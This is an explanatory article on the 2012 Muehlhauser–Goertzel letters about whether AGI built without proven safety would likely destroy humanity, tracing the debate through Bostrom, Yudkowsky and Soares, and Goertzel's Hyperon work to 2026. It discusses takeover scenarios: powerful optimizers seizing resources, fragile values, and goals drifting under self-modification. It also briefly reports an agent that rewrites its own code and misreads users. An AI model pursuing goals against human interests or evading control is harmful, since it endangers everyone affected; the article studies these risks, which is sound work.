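# The 2012 Muehlhauser–Goertzel dialogue on AGI risk and the "Scary Idea"

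## The people, the institute and the claim in dispute

The Muehlhauser–Goertzel dialogue is an exchange of sixteen letters, written in the first months of 2012, about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle the range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Luke Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that studied how to make such machines safe, and Ben Goertzel was trying to build an AGI. They argued over what Goertzel had named the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AGI without a design proved safe in advance will very probably end the human race. Muehlhauser published the letters in two parts on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI started in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders.

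The institute's worry came from the prospect of an intelligence explosion. Once machines can improve machines, each generation could build a better one, and their abilities could grow rapidly. A very fast explosion is called a hard takeoff. People might then get no second chance to correct a machine's aims, so the institute wanted the aims to be right from the start. It used the term "Friendly AI" for an AGI designed to reliably respect human values.

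### The institute and the two correspondents

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In its early tax filings, the institute said its purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. By 2010, its stated purpose in the filings was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and support other people's research. From 2006 to 2012 it also ran the Singularity Summits, yearly conferences on the upheaval that many futurists expect once machines surpass human intelligence. Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. In January 2013 it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013).

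Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalled that one of his first jobs was to spend more than a hundred hours with the staff writing the institute's first strategic plan. The institute hired him in September and made him executive director in November, about two months before he wrote his first letter to Goertzel.

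Goertzel had worked on AGI for far longer. He ran the AI company Novamente, had been refining one AGI design since about 1996, and chaired the programme committee of the first conference on AGI in 2008, as UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel* records. He also led OpenCog, an open-source project meant to turn his design into working software. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011), an interview published seven months before the letters began, still lists him among the institute's advisers.

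The fullest account of these ties is Goertzel's own, and it comes from Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. In 2008, he wrote, the institute and Novamente jointly put up the seed money for OpenCog, which started from Novamente's code. He took the title "Director of Research" at the institute while it was helping to fund the project, but he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. The relationship shrank after Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar, and Goertzel eventually gave up the title. The job looks bigger in Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a biography in which he oversees the direction of the institute's whole research division. That reads like a job description, though, and Timelines also limits his work there to OpenCog and related projects, so Goertzel's more modest version is probably the right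 one. (The dates fit less neatly: Timelines puts his appointment in 2007, a year before the OpenCog grant.)

### The Scary Idea and its two strengths

On 10 October 2010 Goertzel published a blog post estimating that 33 people could build an "AGI toddler", a childlike system that people could then teach and study, in five years for about $25 million. Readers influenced by the institute's thinking left many hostile comments on a recent post about his project, evidently this one. As he retold it, they hoped OpenCog would fail so that he would not kill everybody, and one wrote that anyone going ahead without complete certainty of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this commenter probably had no direct link to the institute, and in 2012 he said that its leading figures had not written the nasty comments. Other people emailed to ask what he thought of the institute's views.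 He responded to the comments and emails on 29 October with the post that gave the Scary Idea its name.

Goertzel's main formulation of the Scary Idea is that progress toward advanced AGI, without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" or something close to it, is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He offered this wording as a fair approximation of a claim that many people had expressed differently, and he complained that hardly anyone explained what "provably" meant. His best guess was that it meant using mathematical arguments to establish the machine's safety, given assumptions that some responsible party found reasonable.

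In the letters, Goertzel stated the Scary Idea more strongly. On 10 March 2012 he described it as the claim that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness is "almost certain to kill all humans". He had already written "almost sure to kill us all" further down the 2010 post, so he used both the weaker and the stronger version from the beginning, and he never settled on one.

The choice between "almost certain" and "highly likely" affects what each side has to show. Suppose that an AGI with well-meant goals and a careful upbringing, but no proof of safety, would turn out harmless one time in four. Then "almost certain" would be false, but "highly likely" would still be true. Defending the stronger claim requires an argument that covers practically every unproved design, and a critic can refute it by showing one route with a decent chance of ending well. The difference matters less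 for deciding what to do, since someone who put the chance of extinction at 75 per cent would presumably stop work just as fast as someone who put it at 99. Both versions go well beyond saying that AGI *could* wipe out humanity, which Goertzel had granted in 2010.

### The letters and the common ground

Muehlhauser wrote first, on 13 January 2012, and Goertzel replied the same day. Three more letters followed by 21 January. Goertzel wrote again seven weeks later, on 10 March, and the two exchanged four more letters the next day. These ten letters make up *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), which must have appeared in March, because a LessWrong post of 31 March links to it. The remaining six letters begin on 11 April and end with Muehlhauser's farewell of 1 May and an undated final letter from Goertzel. They make up *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part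 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), which went up on 5 May.

The first letter opens with six statements on which Muehlhauser thought the two of them agreed:

1. Involuntary death is bad, and the right technology can prevent it.
2. Humans can enhance themselves by merging with technology.
3. Humanity is on a risky course in general: powerful technologies can destroy it, people are often stupid, and they are unlikely to halt technological progress of their own accord.
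4. AGI is likely this century.
5. AGI will completely transform the world, after a slow or a hard takeoff. It is a potential existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival), but if people go about it wisely it could be the best thing that ever happens to them.
6. Good results from AGI will require careful effort.

Goertzel disputed none of these, and the third closely follows the closing paragraphs of his own 2010 post. Muehlhauser later put a slightly reworded version of the list to the AI researchers Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard in dialogues for the same series. In the version discussed in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), AGI would only "greatly" transform the world.

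Neither Muehlhauser nor Goertzel thought AGI was far-fetched, centuries away or harmless. They disagreed about how likely it was to cause human extinction, and about what "careful effort" should consist of.

### The dispute over method

Muehlhauser did not go straight to either question. He suspected a disagreement further down, about how to reason at all. Two scientists with the same method can still favour different models of the same data, he wrote, and that is an ordinary disagreement. A scientist and a theologian end up with different models because they follow different rules for reaching conclusions. He feared that he and Goertzel were in the second position, partly because Goertzel had once tweeted a line by the novelist William S. Burroughs calling rational thought "a failed experiment". (Goertzel replied that he had mostly just found it funny.)

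Muehlhauser called his own method "Technical Rationality". It draws on the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory, and on the psychology of how human brains fail to follow them. At the centre is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a hypothesis has a 1 per cent probability of being true, and a piece of evidence would turn up 90 per cent of the time if the hypothesis were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. Someone who sees that evidence should raise the probability to about 8 per cent. Many people would intuitively put it far higher, and Muehlhauser wanted reasoners to correct this kind of error.

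Goertzel brought up two classic arguments that beliefs should obey this rule, in order to attack them. Bruno de Finetti's argument is about betting. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1 whatever the weather. Anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability is open to a guaranteed loss like this, known as a Dutch book. Richard Cox started from consistency. If a reasoner expresses degrees of belief as numbers that meet a few conditions, the numbers must behave like probabilities. One condition is that different routes to the same conclusion must give it the same number.

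Goertzel thought these were beautiful pieces of mathematics that do not apply to real minds. He wrote that Cox's condition sounds sensible but that only a mind with unlimited computing power could meet it. For example, arithmetic already determines whether a particular 300-digit number is prime, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would assign a probability of 0 or 1 to its being prime. A mathematician working by hand for an afternoon has to settle for a probability in between, and will get different estimates from different methods.

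Muehlhauser replied the next day that nobody has infinite computing power, but that probability theory is an ideal finite beings can approximate. He argued that science works better than faith or tradition because it comes closer to that ideal, though it is still far from it. He therefore thought that an AI meant to model reality as accurately as possible should run on computable approximations of Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical recipe for perfect prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far, gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that each extra bit halves its influence, and predicts from the weighted total.

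On 21 January Goertzel made his objection more specific. He argued that no theorem establishes the best method for a reasoner with very limited resources, and that Muehlhauser was assuming that explicit use of the probability rules remains best even where the conditions behind the proofs fail. Goertzel called this assumption "an act of faith". He also thought the Bayesian account of science naive, since it leaves out the social side of how scientists come to accept something as evidence.

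"Approximate" can mean getting results close to the ideal or working in a similar way, and the two can differ, as they do in chess. Perfect play would mean following every possible line to the end of the game. A program that imitates this as far as its clock allows, examining every legal move to the same depth, will generally lose to one that discards most lines on a rough judgement and looks deeply into the rest. The second program works less like the ideal, but its moves are closer to perfect play. If Muehlhauser meant similar results, his position is hard to dispute but gives an engineer little help with the design. If he meant a similar procedure, he needed the theorem that Goertzel said was missing.

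Goertzel's other remarks suggest that he mostly meant results. He had once consulted on a project about cognitive biases in data analysts, and doubted that reducing the biases would help them more than, say, a better workplace culture would. Muehlhauser answered that if the training wasn't worth the effort, Technical Rationality would imply not doing it. Goertzel then distinguished believing that rationality is the right way to solve problems in principle from believing that explicitly using its tools works well in practice. His point about limited resources is a much stronger objection to the second belief than to the first. Muehlhauser conceded that no machine would ever run Solomonoff induction and said his point had been that it is provably optimal given infinite computation, which leaves the step from infinite to finite minds without an argument.

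Goertzel's position also has a large gap. The lack of a proof that approximating probability theory is best gives no reason to expect anything else to do better, and he had no rival standard to offer. He advised people to reason incisively but also listen to heart and gut. When Muehlhauser asked how one would program that into an AI, Goertzel said he did not know how he would build a machine to model reality as accurately as possible, and was not sure that this was the right aim. He strongly suspected that psychic phenomena such as precognition were real, and held that current science deals poorly with them, as it does with consciousness and ethics. Muehlhauser asked whether Bayes' theorem stops being true when the evidence concerns consciousness or precognition. Goertzel replied that it is always formally true, but that with consciousness, part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as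 evidence. He saw a different problem with psychic effects, which may depend on unknown features of the situation, so that nobody knows how to set up controlled experiments to measure them. That argument does little to support precognition, since it could equally be used to excuse a failure to find any effect. His own software relied on probability throughout, with a reasoning engine called Probabilistic Logic Networks and a built-in preference for short programs that he took from Solomonoff's theory. He regarded these as good tools among several.

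Muehlhauser put all this first because people who share a method can hope to settle disagreements by exchanging evidence, while the same evidence may lead people who don't share one to disagree more. The question also bears directly on AGI. If very capable minds approximate a known mathematical ideal, a theorist can work out something about their behaviour before anyone builds one. But if intelligence with limited computing resources is a combination of partial methods, as in OpenCog, conclusions drawn from the ideal may not apply, and researchers will have to learn much more by studying the machines themselves.

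Still, the later letters suggest that he overestimated the gap. By 21 January he was no longer sure how much the two really disagreed about Solomonoff induction and Bayesian probability. When Goertzel turned to the Scary Idea in March, he asked for a clear argument in the style of analytic philosophy and named a recent paper on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers as the model. Muehlhauser answered the next day that he wanted exactly the same thing.

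## Goertzel's case against the Scary Idea

About a year and a half before he asked the institute for a written argument, Goertzel had tried to reconstruct one himself. In his 2010 post, which IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) also put on its website, he wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear case for the Scary Idea. So he pieced together four premises from discussions and from what he had read online:

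1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could rapidly end up with little or no respect for the real ones.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design is very likely to produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

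Together, the premises imply that an advanced AGI without a proof of safety will probably have a hard takeoff, and that the resulting superhuman machine will probably belong to the vast majority of possible minds whose aims leave no room for people. Goertzel agreed that this makes sense if one accepts them.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. His one doubt was that enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness with the universe and make a mind reluctant to crush others, but he was no surer of this than of its opposite. He was more confident that human values are fairly robust, because they have changed over time, already take many forms and will keep changing alongside technology. This is a weak reply, because those changes all happened inside human brains and societies, and so are little evidence of what a machine would do with an imperfect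 copy of human values.

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of how a takeoff without a proof of safety would be likely to end. He thought the odds would depend on features of the machine that researchers would identify over years and decades by experimenting with early AGIs.

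Most of these answers amount to "we don't know", which is enough to weaken a claim of near-certainty. Suppose the argument needs three things to happen: a hard takeoff, the loss of whatever respect for people the machine began with, and new goals that lead it to kill everyone. If each has a 50 per cent chance (an invented number) once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. To get to 90 per cent, each step would need a probability of about 96.5 per cent. Someone who is unsure about every step therefore can't believe the Scary Idea. But a 12.5 per cent chance of extinction is far from negligible, and the calculation covers only one route to disaster, since a slow takeoff could also end badly. Goertzel worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction.

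### Nobody builds a mind at random

In 2012 Goertzel attacked the premise he had criticized least in 2010. On 11 March he told Muehlhauser about a class on the singularity that he and his father had taught at Rutgers University in 2010, where Anna Salamon of the institute gave a guest lecture. In his paraphrase, she told the students that a superhuman AGI would be "ALMOST SURE" to destroy humanity unless its makers based it carefully on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random from "mind space" has effectively no chance of being Friendly.

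Goertzel objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with a "Friendly-looking" goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, though unlike humans it would tend to choose its actions rationally according to its goals. People would then raise it in a caring way and bring it into society. By his account, Salamon fell back on saying that the risk was still above zero and that, with such high stakes, it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he had had much the same argument with five other people from the institute's circle, including Yudkowsky and Vassar. The letters contain only Goertzel's account of these conversations, and Muehlhauser sympathised on the condition that he was remembering them correctly.

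Goertzel's objection is decisive against the argument as he reported it. The share of friendly minds among all possible minds can't predict a project's outcome unless the project picks minds more or less at random. But the argument is easy to repair. Nobody writes software by choosing characters at random either, and first drafts still usually fail, because most programs that are nearly right don't work. The risk depends on how precisely the builders can control the design and how narrow the range of Friendly designs is. The phrase "Friendly-looking" also leaves the main difficulty unresolved, since the institute's whole worry was about machines that look Friendly and aren't. Goertzel had removed one reason for near-certainty, but the probability itself remained open.

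Goertzel asked the institute to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or say that it was a common intuition in the institute's community for which no rigorous argument yet existed. Muehlhauser promised to attempt the argument and immediately admitted that nobody had published a satisfactory one. Goertzel thought any of the three responses would be honest, but he considered it dishonest to announce the idea with confidence and then retreat, when challenged, to "better safe than sorry". He also had a personal grievance, because the institute's supporters used the claim against his work. He said he would stop if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would "most probably" be destructive.

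I think that promise leaves out the most important case, which is someone who gives up the claim of near-certainty and puts the risk at one in eight, but still wants the builders to stop. Goertzel dismissed "better safe than sorry" as a platitude and never said what he would do at those odds.

### Proof, experiment and the AI Nanny

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could meet the institute's standard. In the 2010 post he pointed out that mathematicians prove things about idealised computers, while real ones obey physical laws that scientists sometimes revise. He argued that no proof could rule out surprises such as aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they eat it. Even someone who proved that a certain kind of machine will always pursue goal G would still have to turn "keep people safe" into a mathematically precise G, and Goertzel thought that people grasp their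 values mostly through habit, empathy and experience. He thought a machine would probably learn those values best by spending time with people, but it would be hard to guarantee the result. He also strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have some fundamental unpredictability.

The worries about physics and aliens apply equally to bridge calculations, which engineers trust anyway. Writing down G is a much more serious problem. Muehlhauser and Goertzel did not disagree about this. In April 2012, Muehlhauser wrote that people are still confused about what exactly they want.

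Goertzel considered his own GOLEM the closest thing to a provably safe AGI that he knew of. GOLEM is a design for a superintelligent machine that rewrites itself extensively and might plausibly keep its original goals throughout. It would need far too much computing power to be practical, but he still rated it above anything the institute had published on Friendly AI.

Goertzel wanted to build weak systems first, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study these systems' ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide with much better knowledge whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or do something else. OpenCog was meant to be one of these early systems. In January 2012 he described its design as perhaps half implemented, and expected the finished program to be a childlike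 "idiot savant" that people would have to educate.

Goertzel's plan depends heavily on his view of takeoff, because it requires a period in which machines are advanced enough for researchers to learn something about AGI ethics from them but too weak to be dangerous. He acknowledged that anyone who believed the Scary Idea would fear that even these early systems might improve themselves into something that destroys everyone.

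One of the later options on his list was an "AI Nanny", a machine that would watch over humanity and prevent AGI and other technologies from going wrong. In a paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon had suggested that making one would probably require a way to keep an AI's goals stable while it radically modified itself. Goertzel replied that a Nanny could be significantly smarter than people without an architecture oriented toward radical self-modification. Muehlhauser agreed that the idea deserved several papers, but he expected advanced AIs to want to improve themselves, as people do, because greater ability would help them achieve their final goals. If he is right, a Nanny might try to modify itself radically even if it wasn't designed to.

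### Starting a project and stopping one

In his last letter, Goertzel applied his complaint about intuitions to himself. He had a strong intuition that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could rationally defend only the claim that both things seemed plausible. He thought the institute was in the same position with its fears.

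Goertzel wrote that in a modern democracy, a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, even a large one, but getting someone else's work banned takes either a "really thoroughly ironclad logical argument" or a great deal of hysteria. He could therefore attract people to OpenCog with his intuitions, but the institute would need more than intuitions to shut it down. He acknowledged that Muehlhauser hadn't said he wanted to halt AGI development.

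This was a fair description of politics, but it is much less convincing as a rule about who has the burden of proof. Societies let people act on hunches partly because those people bear much of the harm if they are wrong. A company has to show evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it, because patients would bear the harm. AGI is more like the drug, given the worst case that Goertzel himself granted.

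Goertzel's best defence is that people would also die if AGI were delayed. In 2010 he answered the Holocaust comment by saying that his view was closer to "you're killing my grandma", since advanced AGI could cure diseases and greatly extend life. He also suspected that people could not cope with technologies such as nanotechnology and biotechnology without AGI's help. The argument works only if the extra lives saved by building AGI sooner outweigh the extra risk, and he had declined to estimate that risk.

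### Bostrom, drifting goals and "π percent"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contained the kind of systematic treatment that Goertzel had been asking for. In a long review with the same main title, Goertzel (2015) reduced Bostrom and Yudkowsky's outlook to six tenets. He tended to agree with four of them: that superintelligence is very probably possible, that self-improving machines are a very likely route to it, that people will usually find it very hard to predict how it will develop, and that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals will probably lose those goals if it can modify itself freely. He partly accepted the fifth, that a self-modifying superintelligence will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values. He mostly rejected the sixth, that this would quite likely bring the end of the human race.

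Goertzel again appealed to uncertainty. Machines far beyond us might go elsewhere and leave us alone, and we can't predict this any better than ants can predict whether settlers on a new continent will destroy their colonies. The comparison isn't very comforting, since builders routinely destroy ant colonies. But he had conceded a lot since 2010. If a machine with friendly goals will probably lose them, a good upbringing can't be enough, and we have to hope that its next goals will also spare people. He even credited Yudkowsky with arguing "elegantly" that value is fragile, at least for machines with short explicit goals. Such a machine might, if told to make people happy, put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. Goertzel thought an AI that absorbed human values through contact with people could avoid this particular problem.

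His account of Bostrom changed more abruptly. In 2010 he had named Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as knowledgeable thinkers who knew the institute's views and did not accept the Scary Idea. Five years later he wrote that Bostrom presented the idea "more rigorously and soberly" than anyone at the institute, though with no stronger arguments. Bostrom may have become more pessimistic in between, but the change is at least partly in how Goertzel interpreted him. Goertzel wrote that Bostrom never says outright in the book that AGI built by ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone. He inferred this belief from the book's emphasis and tone, and from chapter titles such as "Is the default outcome doom?".

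Goertzel's attitude to proof seems to have hardened. In May 2024 he responded to a paper on guaranteed-safe AI with a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". On 1 October 2025 he published *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Goertzel said that his 2010 post had "largely the same upshot" as the new one, and he repeated his objection about random minds. He wrote that real AGIs will be our "mind children" and will start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

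He now put more weight on who controls AGI. He argued that AGI with thousands or millions of contributors and overseers would be less likely to pursue a narrow, destructive goal, and that alarm about extinction could push the work into secrecy or hand it to a small elite. He also accused the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader commented on the post that Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower claim, only about current technologies. This correction matters because Goertzel says his own system is very different from current ones.

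In May 2026 Goertzel debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Shapira asked him for his probability of doom. Goertzel said there was no rational way to estimate it, and joked that if he had to pick a number he would say "π percent", because pi is a very nice number. He expected human-level AGI around 2029, give or take a few years, and significantly superhuman AI within another six to twelve months.

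That very short gap leaves little time to learn by experiment, so researchers must do nearly all of their learning on systems below human level. It is consistent with Goertzel's 2010 view that progress *up to* human level would be gradual. He also told Shapira that the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence worried him most, since rival governments might try to use the machines against one another.

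Even so, Goertzel said he would speed development up. He first wished for a dial that took account of who was building the AI. Shapira then specified that everyone's next breakthrough would arrive in half the time. Goertzel accepted because he thought his team would get to AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government anyway. If he is wrong about the race, the change would only help his rivals get there sooner. His argument is poor even if he is right. Suppose his team needs three years and its nearest rival four. Halving both times keeps his team in front, but cuts its lead from a year to six months and the time left for studying early systems from three years to a year and a half.

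By the time of the debate, Goertzel had also changed his mind about whether an AGI's goals would drift. In 2015 he had thought that a friendly AGI would probably lose its original goals if it could modify itself freely. In the debate he said he had a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right architecture would probably remain compassionate as it modified itself. The two statements can both be true, since the first is about self-modification in general and the second is about a carefully designed machine, but he no longer presents drift as the likely outcome.

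Goertzel acknowledged limits to the newer claim. A superintelligence with plenty of computing power could simulate the effects of a change before making it. A machine at roughly human level could not do this nearly as well, and he had no proof that its goals would remain stable. He had also been unable to convince himself that an AGI with nasty goals would become kind. So his mathematical reassurance applies only after the stage he considers most dangerous. The claim is also in tension with the 2015 review, where he argued that in a struggle between AGIs, the winners would probably be those that did not insist on keeping their goals fixed. He thought such a struggle unlikely then, but by 2026 an arms race was one of his main fears.

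### From OpenCog to Hyperon

OpenCog did not produce the AGI toddler Goertzel had hoped to build in five years, and its developers went on to design a successor. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes this system, which combines many AI methods. The developers believe it can reach human-level AGI and beyond by learning on its own and from human education and supervision. They do not think large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do this alone or as the centre of a larger design.

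Robotics and Automation News reported that a first alpha version appeared in November 2025 at the Web Summit in Lisbon. It was a toolkit for researchers and, according to IT Brief Australia, included improved versions of Atomspace, which stores knowledge as a network of connected items, and MeTTa, the project's programming language. Six months later Goertzel told Shapira that after three years of work the underlying infrastructure "basically works", and that the team was rebuilding a couple of decades' worth of prototypes on it.

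The part that excited Goertzel most was OmegaClaw, an agent that joins a language model to Hyperon's memory and reasoning and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It is close to the kind of early system he had wanted to study since 2010, and it was already misbehaving in small ways. It sometimes misunderstood what a user wanted and did the wrong thing. It also occasionally broke itself by editing its own code, so the team had it test changes on a clone first. Goertzel did not consider OmegaClaw an AGI or think it was clever enough to be dangerous in its own right. He expected to add a goal system built around compassion by the end of the summer, so the agent could modify itself before it had one.

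The project was also short of money and computing power. In spring 2026, Goertzel's *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* appealed for partners and capital for OpenBGI, a new venture with for-profit and non-profit arms that would develop Hyperon further. After that summer's AGI conference, his *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* described plans for a "governed, guided self-improvement loop". The team would start with a group of OmegaClaw agents, measure their performance and improve them step by step, because tuning dozens of AI components at once seemed intractable.

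AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published in September by an organisation Goertzel leads, examined statements by Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman that AGI had arrived, or probably had, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Neither had defined AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Goertzel's reason for speeding everyone up was that his team would finish first, but an alpha toolkit and an agent that sometimes disables itself are weak evidence that his team is ahead. He may still be right that AGI needs more than a language model.

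## The institute's case and its search for a written argument

The four premises that Goertzel attacked in 2010 were his own reconstruction. The letters contain one compact version from the institute's side, which Muehlhauser wrote on 19 April 2012. He thought the word "intelligence" might be confusing matters, so he replaced it with "optimization power", roughly an agent's ability to steer the world toward whatever it prefers, across a very broad range of preferences and surroundings. His argument then has three steps:

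1. Machines with vastly more optimization power than humans will arrive in the next century or two.
2. What humans want is complex and fragile, and people don't fully understand it themselves.
3. Such a machine will therefore "almost certainly" be optimizing the world for something other than what humans want.

His example was a machine whose final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem then unsolved. The machine would simply be very good at pursuing this goal "by whatever means necessary", which might include using energy and materials that people need to live.

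An invented example shows why a small mistake in the goal might be so harmful. Suppose people need food, medicine and freedom, and their welfare is the three amounts multiplied together, so it is zero if any one is missing. A machine has 100 units of effort to divide, but its makers left freedom out of its goal, so it maximizes food times medicine. An equal split would give a welfare of about 37,000. A weak machine that can shift only a few units from that split might reach 35, 35 and 30, which would lower welfare by less than 1 per cent. A powerful one reaches 50, 50 and 0, and welfare falls to zero. Both machines have the same faulty goal, but the powerful one does more damage because it is better at pursuing it.

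If welfare were the *sum* of the three amounts, the same mistake would not reduce it. So the argument depends heavily on the word "fragile", which Muehlhauser didn't defend in the letter. He said more in *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, where he and Helm imagined a very powerful machine following various moral rules to the letter. A machine told to minimize suffering, for example, could kill everyone painlessly. Such cases are a good argument against giving a powerful machine a short rule, but a much weaker one against Goertzel's plan to raise a machine among people.

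Goertzel attacked a different step. He replied the next day that he wasn't confident that a superhuman machine would be "usefully describable as optimizing anything". He wrote that a dog might think of a human as an "eating and mating power", which would be partly right but miss most of what people do. This is a fair warning against Muehlhauser's "almost certainly", but it is no reason to feel safe, since a machine that nobody can describe might still take what people need. In his last letter, Muehlhauser referred readers to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro on why advanced systems would come to behave like optimizers, and neither man pursued the point further in the dialogue.

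### Muehlhauser's concession

By then Muehlhauser, who headed the institute, had already answered Goertzel's three demands. In that answer, on 11 March, he conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute but that no published argument for it satisfied him. He promised to write up arguments for the idea, or for "whatever I end up believing" if trying to formalize them changed his mind.

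Goertzel complained that when he challenged people at the institute, they sent him to Yudkowsky's blog posts and told him the arguments were implicit there. He recalled that Michael Anissimov, a long-time staff member, had promised him a systematic write-up after the 2010 post but never produced it. Muehlhauser said he found the situation very frustrating too. He wished Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written something like Chalmers's paper ten years earlier.

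Muehlhauser could offer "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a paper he had written with Salamon. According to his *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, it was then under peer review for a Springer volume. Its three main claims were that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI then has a good chance of following through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion "could destroy everything we value" while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

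Goertzel agreed with nearly all of this but found it rather unexciting, calling it "plain vanilla Singularitarianism". He thought the third claim was so hedged that it was almost obvious. He was right that the claim falls well short of the Scary Idea, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster would make "could" true. Muehlhauser agreed that the paper covered only the basics. He had wanted to establish first that the institute's claims didn't depend on Kurzweil's curves of accelerating progress, that technological prediction is hard, and that many paths lead to an intelligence explosion.

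### Two attempts on LessWrong

Kaj Sotala, who was doing paid work for the institute, thought Goertzel's complaint was valid and tried to supply the missing argument within the month. Sotala's *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012) responds to Goertzel's plan to build a Friendly-looking machine and raise it with care. The argument has eight premises, and its main idea is that a machine's goals are made of concepts, such as "person" or "happy", and that humans can't fully define their own. Many concepts fit the same observations, so a machine that learns them from human behaviour could end up with slightly different ones. Its makers couldn't check, because they can't inspect its concepts. Eventually they would lose control of the machine, and it might exploit any difference, with catastrophic results.

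One reader asked why a superhuman machine told to "make people happy" would fail to work out what its makers meant. Sotala answered that a machine doesn't interpret its programming the way a servant interprets an order, because the programming is what the machine *is*. People who learn why evolution made them hungry still get hungry when hunger doesn't serve that purpose. This is a good answer, but it shows only that understanding human wishes doesn't guarantee caring about them, and it leaves open whether a well-raised machine would come to care. Another commenter, reading as a theoretical computer scientist, complained that Sotala had numbered some informal ideas to make them look rigorous and had never defined an AGI.

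Sotala concluded that there was "a very large chance" of an unfriendly machine, which is close to the weaker version of the Scary Idea. He called the text an informal draft that could become a proper paper if people found the reasoning solid. In the comments he said he hadn't yet answered one critic because the institute had so far preferred to keep him working on other things. Although the institute had just admitted that it had no published argument for its most alarming claim, getting one was apparently not urgent for it.

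Another reader, commenting under the first part of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue, couldn't see why anyone thought the argument was missing, and wrote it out in four steps. First, a hard takeoff makes an AI enormously powerful very quickly. Second, once the AI understands its own workings, it makes its goals permanent. Third, if those goals leave out anything that humans value, the results will be horrible. Fourth, human values are not a natural category, so an AI has practically no chance of arriving at them unless somebody programs them in precisely. The reader considered only the first step really speculative.

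A second commenter disagreed, saying that the arguments for fixed goals were questionable and that nobody had offered impressive technical support for the last two steps. The commenter added that human minds also look like a patchwork of programs, yet ended up somewhat friendly and sometimes devoted to art or ideas. The first reader replied that this had happened only once.

That reader also worked out that if Goertzel thought a machine's goals needn't be exact, he would have to believe one of two things. Either goals fairly close to human values move closer to them before they become fixed, or the range of acceptable goals is so wide that slightly wrong goals are still acceptable. The reader called both beliefs articles of faith. That was reasonable in 2012, but the institute also had no measurements showing that the range of acceptable goals was tiny or that nothing would move a machine's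 goals toward human values.

### Karnofsky and the assumption of an agent

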